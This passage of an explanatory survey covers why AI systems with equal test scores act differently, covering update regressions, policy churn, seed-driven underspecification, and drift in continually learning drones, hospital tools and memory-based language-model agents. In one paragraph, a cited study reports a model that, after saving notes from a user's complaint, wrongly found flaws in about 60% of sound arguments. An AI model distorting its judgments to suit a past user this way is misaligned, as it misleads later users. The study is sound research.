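| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Arithmetic word problems | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programming tasks | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
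| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The gains in accuracy are similar, but the losses differ by a factor of about twenty, so a user could not tell from the accuracy figures alone which update was disruptive. Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since flips were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. That explanation works less well for mathematics and programming, where low confidence predicted flips less well. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

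Replacing a single component can have the same effect. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the queries whose results get worse when an independently trained search component replaces an old one.

### Policy churn

Systems that learn by reinforcement can change their behaviour much faster than one would expect from their scores. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Atari video games and found that a single adjustment of an agent's weights changed its preferred action in about 9% of situations for one type of agent and 6% for another. The researchers had informally asked more than 50 specialists how many adjustments it would take to change 10% of an agent's choices, and the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each adjustment changed about 5% of choices.

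One of the agents learned from only 32 moments of play at a time. Correcting its weights for those moments also shifts its behaviour in unrelated situations, because the same weights determine what it does everywhere. If the agent estimates the value of climbing at 5.01 and of going around at 5.00, a tiny shift is enough to reverse its choice. Schaul and colleagues found less of this churn with a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which unintended changes in the estimated values alter the agent's choices, which then affect the next round of estimates.

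Churn can also be useful, because it makes the agent try different things. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random actions from the agent's play during training, performance collapsed in most of the games they showed. Suppressing churn in an adaptive drone may therefore slow its learning.

Churn matters less to the operator of a frozen system, who uses only the version the maker chose to release. But if the maker briefly resumes training and releases the result, the drone may act differently in many situations even though its score has barely changed. The number of such situations is hard to predict from the Atari figures, because a choice that changes in one adjustment may change back in the next.

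### Whether people notice an update

Operators can deliberately relearn a system only if they know it has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice. The researchers asked 252 people to use face recognition to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. For each of eight searches, they randomly assigned an older or a newer model without telling the participant which. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches and returned about 20 results on average, compared with 54% and 378 results for the older one.

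Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since their last search 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing. They picked out 62.64% of the matches in the better model's results and 56.05% in the older model's, a small gain. Nearly every search used a new portrait, and participants had little time to get used to either model, so an experienced operator might do better.

Tesla sends new driver-assistance software to its cars over the air, so drivers know that updates happen. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes users of FSD Beta, a trial version of Tesla's most advanced driver assistance. One driver tried every release on the same stretches of road and stopped using it on any stretch where it repeatedly did something bad. Another mostly stopped using the system when a release seemed unsafe in the local area. Testing each release is a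 sensible way to relearn how the system behaves, but the driver discovers new errors in traffic, and only on the roads chosen for the test.

Some drivers get no such warning. Mohanty and colleagues recount that after an FSD update in September 2023, a car swerved towards the median at high speed and its driver had to intervene. Other drivers reported similar problems and were confused about what had changed. A Tesla owner quoted by JD Power, a market research company, complained about having to look through the settings after updates because Tesla did not explain what the changes did.

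These accounts do not show how many drivers misunderstand their cars after an update. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for studies that change a vehicle's abilities partway through and measure whether drivers recognise its new limits. It also recommends tracking software versions so researchers can link a decline in drivers' readiness to the update that caused it.

### What the remedies cost

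Release notes are the easiest remedy. In *Software Updates*, part of the Model 3 manual, Tesla tells owners to read the notes after an update and warns that they cannot return to an earlier version. An owner who dislikes a change described in the notes can therefore only avoid using the feature.

A bigger difficulty is knowing what to write in the note. A developer can easily list new buttons and features, but to describe new errors it must run both versions on many cases and look for a pattern in the cases where their answers differ. A note such as "Less reliable for patients over 75" would have helped the doctor. If the 30 new errors have nothing obvious in common, no short note can describe them.

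A vague note about an update may not help users much. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who knew that a new model was available but had no details about it. Over two weeks, the users developed conflicting theories of how the two models worked. One thought the older model was slower, although both took the same time to return results.

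Choosing demonstrations well can make them work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a small grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the researchers replaced the agent's policy with one that better fitted the corrections. Some participants then watched the old and new policies on the grid they had just used, while others watched them on a grid where the two policies' scores differed most. The participants had to decide whether to keep the update, knowing that it might have made the agent worse.

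When an update was harmful across the full set of grids, people who saw the largest differences made the correct decision 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar grid. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume an update is an improvement unless they see evidence against it. The familiar grid was still the better guide to whether the agent had improved on that grid. To use this method with a drone, a developer would first have to find the situations where the versions differ most, which is much harder outside a small grid with known scores.

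*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) proposes showing drivers how a new autopilot behaves before they use it, including when it will prompt them to take over and where it might fail. The main drawback of any such training is the time it takes. If 200 pilots each need half an hour per update, weekly updates require 100 pilot-hours a week.

Compatibility penalties may make the system slightly less accurate or worse at learning new tasks. In return, they reduce the cost of retraining operators, who have less to relearn when an update introduces fewer new errors, as Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* points out.

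Developers can also keep the old version running and use it for risky cases. Sheng and Lu tried using the old language model for the 10% of requests most likely to flip. In three trials, the better warning signal caught between 29% and 40% of the flips, but only one trial produced a clear gain in overall accuracy. In the others, the old model's mistakes roughly cancelled the benefit. A drone would also have to carry both policies, and its pilot would have to predict a mixture of the two.

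The last option is to release updates less often. In the worked example, an expert operator loses 600 cents per 1,000 cases while still relying on old knowledge, and gains 160 cents per 1,000 cases after learning the new version. If relearning takes 1,000 cases, the operator needs another 3,750 to recover the loss, and is worse off if the next update arrives before 4,750 cases have passed. Less frequent releases also spare operators any error that appears in one version and disappears in the next. However, the 70 mistakes that the update would have corrected remain for longer, which is hard to justify if one of them causes crashes.

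### Operators who move between versions

An operator who moves between machines running different versions faces the same problem every time they switch. Suppose half of a drone fleet has the new version from the worked example and half has the old one. A pilot trained on the old version who takes over an updated drone meets 30 unexpected errors per 1,000 cases. A pilot trained on the new version who takes over an older drone meets 70, because the older drone still makes all the mistakes that the update corrected. Under Marvin's payoffs, that second pilot would earn only 2,360 cents.

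Compatibility therefore depends on the direction of the move. From new to old, it is 870/940, or 92.6%. Even an update that introduces no new errors, and so scores 100%, causes problems for anyone who goes back to a machine without it. Developers often release an update to a few units first to limit the damage from a faulty one, but this also creates a mixed fleet.

A pilot who has learned both versions still needs to know which one is on board. If the two are equally likely, the sensible course is to trust the drone only in the 870 cases that both versions get right, which earns 3,480 cents. A pilot who knows the version can earn 3,600 cents with the old one or 3,760 with the new. A clear version label on the control screen would be a cheap way to recover the difference, provided the pilot has learned both versions.

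Car drivers already move between systems that behave differently by design. When the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars, Ford and Nissan systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla and General Motors systems switched it off. A driver used to a Ford might nudge the wheel of a rented Tesla and wrongly assume the car was still helping to steer.

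Few people receive much help with such a change. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 drivers about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centring. Most people who rented or borrowed cars with these systems used them, but few said anyone had talked to them about the technology. Fewer than one in six buyers of new and used cars said the seller had told them what conditions the systems needed or when they might not work as expected. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the exact proportions may not hold for all drivers.

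A military operator has more control over who uses which drone. It can keep each crew with one drone, but this leaves less flexibility when a drone breaks down or a crew member falls ill. It can require crews to qualify separately on each version, which multiplies the training. Or it can update every drone on the same day, so crews have only one version to learn, but then any new error reaches the whole fleet at once.

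## Why systems with equal test scores can have learned different things

A fleet owner can avoid mixed versions by copying one frozen policy onto every drone. This isn't possible when two suppliers each train their own policy for the same job, or when a maker retrains from scratch for next year's release. According to the second premise, the two policies may behave differently even if they get the same score on the same test and neither learns anything after release. An owner who sees equal scores may still treat them as interchangeable.

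Two systems have learned the same thing only if they do the same thing in the same situations, including situations neither has encountered. A test covers only a sample of those situations, and many different rules can produce the same results on that sample.

Suppose a supplier trains a drone to copy a human pilot. The only obstacles in the recorded flights are masts in open country and thickets under forest canopy. The pilot climbed over every mast and flew around every thicket. At least two rules fit the recordings perfectly.

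| Obstacle | Plenty of clear air above? | Narrow? | "Climb if there is clear air" | "Climb if it is narrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast (recorded) | Yes | Yes | Climb | Climb |
| Thicket (recorded) | No | No | Go around | Go around |
| Long wall in the open (new) | Yes | No | Climb | Go around |
| Post under a bridge (new) | No | Yes | Go around | Climb |

Both rules would get full marks on a test with a thousand more masts and thickets, but when the drone flies under the bridge, the second rule steers it into the deck.

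### How the seed picks a rule

Let *a* be 1 if there is plenty of clear air and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if the obstacle is narrow and 0 if not. The drone climbs if

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* − 1 > 0

At a thicket the sum is −1 whatever the weights are, so the drone learns nothing from thickets. At a mast the only requirement is that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights meet it.

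Gradient descent does not determine how the weight is divided between the two inputs either. The slope of the error for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, and in these recordings the two inputs are always equal. Every step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at its random starting value. Suppose Drones C and D differ only in their random seed, which gives C starting weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and D −0.3 and 0.5. If training adds 0.7 to each weight, C ends with 1.2 and 0.4, and D with 0.4 and 1.2. Both climb over masts. At the long wall, C's sum is 0.2, so it climbs, while D's is −0.6, so it goes around.

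In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data but are kept back for testing. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of misleading data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every run on such data should produce a model with the same fault, because relying on the ink improves test results. By contrast, runs of an underspecified procedure can each produce a model with different faults, so a good result from one run is weak evidence about the next.

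In a real network, the starting weights and the order of the training examples both affect what is learned. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two runs disagree as much as changing the whole seed, although this depended on how long training lasted.

### Ordinary tests and stress tests

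Researchers can look for underspecification by repeating a training run with new seeds and then testing the resulting models on unusual cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. In 100 separate runs, they trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

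All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model can do well on the ordinary test this way, but it will wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Even the best models were therefore poor at telling who visited whom, but some had clearly adopted the shortcut more fully than others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the better and worse models lie in separate "basins", meaning that a gradual change in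 weights from one group to the other would pass through networks with higher error. Further training would therefore probably not bring the two groups together.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, then tested them on altered versions of the ordinary test images.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
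|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A run's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on altered ones. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, scored far higher on pixelated images, and its scores on them varied less between runs, by 0.8 points. Its scores still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

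Two runs of the smaller classifier gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary photographs, and on 50.9% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy on the unusual photographs was only 25.9%, so in many of these disagreements both answers were wrong.

Systems intended for hospitals showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Ten versions of a detector for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that variation.

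### Counting the disagreements

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. The basic measure is the share of cases on which two such models, *f* and *g*, disagree:

*D*(*f*, *g*) = (cases where *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)) / (all cases)

Marx and colleagues define two measures for a model already in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of its predictions that could change if the owner switched to a single rival of nearly equal accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one such rival disagrees with the model. In their small example, four simple classifiers are each wrong on a different 25 of 100 cases, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Exactly one of the four classifiers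 gets each case wrong, so ambiguity is 100%.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. If there are only two possible answers and two models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so *D*, the share of cases on which they disagree, cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 2% error can disagree on at most 4% of cases. Less accurate models can disagree more often. In a well-known dataset on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changed under at least one model within 1% of the best one's accuracy, was 44%.

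This limit fails where climbing and going around are both safe, since two faultless drones can then disagree at every obstacle they meet.

More recent work uses disagreement between models as information about individual cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on a single medical model leaves some patients with a result that depends on the random seed, and suggests filtering predictions by how stable they are across models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also checks whether models agree on slightly altered versions of a case. A drone maker could use the same idea to find situations that need more testing, but it would have to train several policies to use one.

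### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

These classifiers are old by the standards of the field, and none of them controlled a machine's movements. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. One was SmolVLA, a small pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. All runs with the same number of demonstrations used the same set of demonstrations.

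*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares a robot arm's performance with a standard offline test, which measures how closely a policy's actions match those in held-out demonstrations. Four SmolVLA policies trained on 200 demonstrations with different seeds had errors within about 1% of one another. In ten attempts each on the real arm, they started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. The offline test could not have revealed this fault because a person was moving the arm in every demonstration, so no held-out case showed an arm that failed to start.

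Cowling also compared SmolVLA with π0.5, a larger pretrained model. With 200 demonstrations, their offline errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA completed the task 38% of the time and π0.5 73% of the time. Among attempts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

Ten attempts is a small sample. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, the number of successes out of ten changed by two on average. Across all amounts of data, SmolVLA seeds differed by somewhat more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.04), while seeds of ACT, a policy trained from scratch, did not (*p* = 0.11). *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that many robotics papers risk measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials.

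Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoided sampling error by using a simulated taxi simple enough to check completely. They trained 100 networks, each with its own seed, to copy the same perfect driver through a shift of five jobs. Software then checked everything each network could do in that shift and proved that 82 of them behaved identically. When they gave five of these 82 a shift of seven jobs, the networks' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. The number of jobs completed is one of each network's inputs, so the longer shift probably gave the networks values that were not in their training data. Five drones could likewise behave identically in every condition an inspection covers and differently in conditions it doesn't.

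Robot developers already choose among policies trained with different random seeds. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some policies for putting a peg in a hole learned to turn the peg by dropping and catching it. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on a real robot, where the timing has to be exact. The developers therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions, and kept the one that performed best.

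Other recent results look more stable. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot policies with three seeds for each of four image-processing components. Average success over twelve simulated tasks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the ranking of the components never changed. Three runs of a driving planner in *CLOVER* (2026) scored within 0.02 points of one another on a standard benchmark. These figures are reassuring for an engineer comparing designs, but they are averages, and the 50 image classifiers also had nearly identical averages on their ordinary test.

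### Why variation between runs can be harmless

Jordan makes a stronger case for not worrying about seeds. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst on the standard test. To check whether a developer would gain by keeping the best run, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the runs' true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.03 points.

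Most of the variation in test scores was therefore luck. Each run gets some borderline images right and others wrong, and over many images these differences cancel out. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives an approximate formula for how much scores should vary when the runs are equally good:

standard deviation ≈ √(error rate / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 cases, the result is √(0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A fleet owner who sees two policies differ by half a point on such a test has no good reason to prefer the higher score. The formula assumes that the runs' votes are well calibrated, so that if 30% of them call an image a cat, about 30% of such images are cats.

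Equal average scores can be enough for an owner who only counts failures across the whole fleet, but they are less useful to a pilot who has to predict what one drone will do at one obstacle. In Jordan's experiments, 36.2% of training runs classified one particular test image correctly. If we pick two runs at random, the chance that exactly one gets it right is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%.

Jordan also found limits to his result. When he trained 1,000 larger classifiers on photographs, the true variation between runs rose from 0.034 points on photographs to 0.257 on sketches. He does not know why unfamiliar images have this effect. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT was unstable even on familiar material, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version on the same task.

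### Similar representations and shared mistakes

A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called its representation, before it produces an answer. In a good representation, a photograph of a cat might be closer to one of a dog than to one of a lorry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as different networks get larger, they measure these distances in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The paper suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, policies from rival suppliers may become more alike without anyone arranging it.

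Some of the measured similarity between models may come from shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more similar to each other (0.864 on a common measure) than trained ones (0.612). It concludes that the models share a way of representing their inputs but reason differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites further technical criticism of the hypothesis and proposes a more modest version, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data.

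Two systems with identical representations could still behave differently. For example, two drones could measure the clear air above a mast identically but climb at different thresholds.

Comparing models' answers gives more direct evidence, and some of it supports convergence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In one case, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

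*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a question has three wrong options, two models guessing at random among them would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the agreement on wrong answers probably comes from the tests, since a good multiple-choice question includes a wrong answer that looks right.

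These results are compatible with Jordan's finding that a network's errors are nearly independent, meaning that a run which misjudges one image is about as likely as other runs to misjudge a second. Some images are still hard for almost every run. Similarly, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary examples. An operator who learns which cases are hard for one system therefore also learns something about competing systems, at least for familiar kinds of case.

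### Where to expect divergence

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five runs of each of several small language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, over the course of training. Early on, the runs became more alike because they were all learning which words are common. They became less alike when they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. Runs of the larger models later became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been before training.

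Agreement between runs also depended on the kind of word. It was highest for frequent words and grammatical ones such as "the", while on rare words the runs disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. Training corrects every run towards the same answer thousands of times for a frequent word but only a few times for a rare one, so predictions of rare words depend more on whatever the network happened to learn elsewhere. Separately trained policies in a drone fleet are likely to show the same pattern, agreeing about a clear sky or an ordinary mast and differing over a crane in fog. Larger models and more data should reduce the number of situations that count as rare, but a small military dataset may leave many.

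More data does not help when several actions are equally good. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) show three training runs in which a simulated cheetah learned to run. One began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop followed by a bigger jump. The reward was for running fast and did not favour any of these starts. Success does narrow the choice somewhat. In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the paths of simulated robot arms under four policies. The paths were closer together when both policies succeeded than when only one did, but they caution that two successful policies do not necessarily move in the same way.

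Developers can reduce this kind of divergence. When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, as in policy churn, separate runs may settle on different ones. Hussing and colleagues spread a policy's choices more evenly across actions wherever its value estimates are uncertain, which keeps separate runs close to a common starting point until the estimates improve. Their method measures uncertainty by comparing two estimators within each run, so it requires no access to the other runs.

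In 18 simulated tasks, the method cut the measured difference between runs by a factor of about 100 with little or no loss of performance. Pushing the runs even closer together reduced one algorithm's performance by about 5% and another's by more than 10%. The researchers also checked the actions themselves, because policies that choose at random can appear similar and still act differently. The actions had moved closer too, and all the simulated cheetahs now began with the same wide jump.

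For classifiers, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes comparing good models directly, correcting the predictions on which they disagree, and training one simple model on the result. Someone must hold all the models at once to do this, which rival suppliers may not allow. Hussing and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but they tested it on runs of the same algorithm on the same task, and two suppliers would rarely have the same algorithm or the same task.

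## How systems that keep learning in service drift apart

Installing the same policy on every drone in a fleet removes the differences that random seeds create, but the drones can drift apart once they start learning from their own flights. This can happen because they meet different conditions, meet the same conditions in a different order, or make choices that determine what they see next. Some may also lose part of their ability to learn.

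### Different local data

Drones A and B drifted apart because one flew over a coast and the other under trees. Hospitals provide a real example. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. The first version used the same formula at every hospital. In 2022, Epic released a second version that a hospital can retrain on its own past patients before using it. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

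In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. For each health system, they calculated the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Ranking accuracy |
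|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. A doctor who learned at Emory to respond to scores of 37 and above would miss many more cases after moving to Michigan, where doctors must respond to scores of 14 and above for the tool to catch 60% of cases.

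Retraining may not be the main reason for these differences, because the hospitals also treat different patients. No site ran an untuned copy for comparison, but the first version, which used the same formula everywhere, allows a rough check. Its ranking accuracy at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a wider spread than the second version's. Retraining may therefore have evened out performance while making the scores harder to transfer between hospitals. However, Epic also changed the type of model between versions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retraining.

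These tools differ from site to site, but they do not necessarily keep learning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, trained its copy on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. The group then left it unchanged throughout a test of more than five months in 2024, and the researchers detected no drift in performance. A tool managed this way diverges from other hospitals' copies when it is trained, then stays the same until someone retrains it.

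### Behaviour that decides what a system learns next

Units that work in identical conditions can still separate by luck. Suppose 100 identical drones all know an old route that succeeds 50% of the time. A new route opens with a true success rate of 70%, which the drones can discover only by flying it. Each drone tries the new route three times and drops it after fewer than two successes. The chance of dropping it is the chance of no successes plus the chance of exactly one:

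0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216

About 22 of the 100 drones therefore go back to the worse route. They never fly the new one again, so they collect no data that could correct the mistake. The chance that two given drones end up on different routes is 2 × 0.216 × 0.784, or about 34%.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the new route's true success rate were 40%, about 35 of the 100 drones would get at least two successes in three tries and adopt it. But they would keep flying the route and, if they kept counting successes, would eventually notice that it was worse than the old one. A drone that wrongly rejects a good route may never correct its mistake, so a fleet that learns this way ends up more cautious than the facts warrant.

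More trials reduce the problem. If each drone made ten attempts and dropped the 70% route after fewer than five successes, only 4.7% would abandon it. Retrying later also helps. If the 22 drones each made three fresh attempts a month later, about five would still be on the old route, and after another month only one would be. A fleet whose members all kept sampling both routes would eventually agree, so separate learning does not always cause lasting differences. But every retry carries a risk when the route really is bad, and operators would not want a drone that had nearly hit a branch to try the route again every month.

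A hospital tool can also influence the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so it can look correct partly because it went off. The effect was probably small in their study, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived and the old version had already been producing alerts. But a hospital that retrained the tool on such records would still be training it partly on the effects of its own alerts.

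### The order of experience, and forgetting

Two drones can have the same experiences in a different order and end up different. Suppose two more copies of the toy drone, E and F, start with the factory weight of 0.6, and each flight moves the weight halfway towards the value that suits the surroundings, which is 0.7 on the coast and 0.4 in the forest. E makes three coastal flights and then three forest flights. F makes the three forest flights first and then the three coastal ones.

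E's weight rises to 0.69 on the coast and then falls to 0.44 in the forest. F's weight falls to 0.43 and then rises to 0.67. At the mast with 20 metres of clear air, E's sum is 0.44 × 2 − 1 = −0.12, so it goes around. F's sum is 0.67 × 2 − 1 = 0.34, so it climbs.

E has also lost most of what it learned on the coast. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The same weights serve both skills, and each training step reduces only the error on the current data. If that data includes no coastal flights, training does not correct weight changes that make E perform worse on the coast.

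Slower learning makes order matter less. If each flight moved the weight only 5% of the way, E and F would both end at about 0.59, and both would climb over the mast. But a drone that learned this slowly would hit more branches before it became cautious in the forest. Engineers can also mix recordings of old flights into the new training data, but the drone must then store them, and someone has to decide which to keep. Another option is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills.

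### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has trained for a long time on changing data may become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units stop learning. In many networks, a unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Training can push a unit's sum below zero for every input the network receives. Slightly changing that unit's weights then has no effect on the output, so the slope of the error with respect to those weights is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. If this happens to enough units, the network has less capacity to learn. Weights can also grow so large that a training step of the usual size barely changes what the network does.

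For a fleet, this means that sending the same new examples to every drone may not make them behave alike again, because a veteran drone could learn less from the examples than a new one does. The owner might have to replace the veteran's policy and lose anything useful the drone had learned. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory networks trained on long sequences of tasks, and it is unclear how much the problem would affect a drone that adjusts itself slightly over a few months.

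### Agents with the same weights and different memories

Software agents built on language models can drift apart without any change to their weights. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) describes four systems in which the agent saves notes about past tasks and adds relevant ones to the model's input when a new task arrives. The agent's policy then depends on both the weights and the notes, so two copies of the same model with different notes may behave differently.

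The differences can be large. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user who described being hurt by uncritical feedback, and then let the models write notes for later sessions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 1% of sound arguments without a memory, and in about 60% of the same arguments with the notes. Two people using this model could get opposite verdicts on the same essay because one of them had once complained to it about uncritical feedback.

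Memories also diverge when agents do the same work. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents through the same tasks three times, with and without each of two memory methods. Agents without a memory got different scores from run to run. Adding memory increased the spread in scores in 17 of 24 comparisons, reduced it in five and left it unchanged in two. On tasks involving a map website, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

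Task order also affected results. One benchmark usually runs from easy tasks to hard ones, and in that order the better memory method raised the success rate by 1.5 points. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, agents with memory did about 4.5 points worse than agents without it. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests software that guesses an agent's next step to save time. Accuracy varied between task orders by at most 1.6 points without memory and by up to 4.4 points with it, although the best memory setting beat having no memory in every order. On a set of simulated household tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes more of the variation to task order (1.8) than to randomness in the model's answers (1.1).

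Some designs are much less sensitive to task order. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) counts how often each skill has succeeded, and the order of the results doesn't affect a count. Early results can still change which skills the agent uses later, as they do for the drones choosing a route, but reordering 80 tasks changed the number of successes by only one. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) adds a controller that accepts or rejects each proposed change to the memory. The paper reports better results and less variation between task orders than when the agent accepts every change.

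Conversation between agents is another source of drift. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, set up groups of eight copies of one model, identical except for a short private brief. The copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no discussion.

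Talking to others may not be the main cause of this shift. Copies that spent the same number of steps writing only to themselves shifted about three-quarters as much, and the difference could be due to chance. On the traits that moved most, all eight groups changed in the same direction, so that part of the shift would not make the groups differ from one another.

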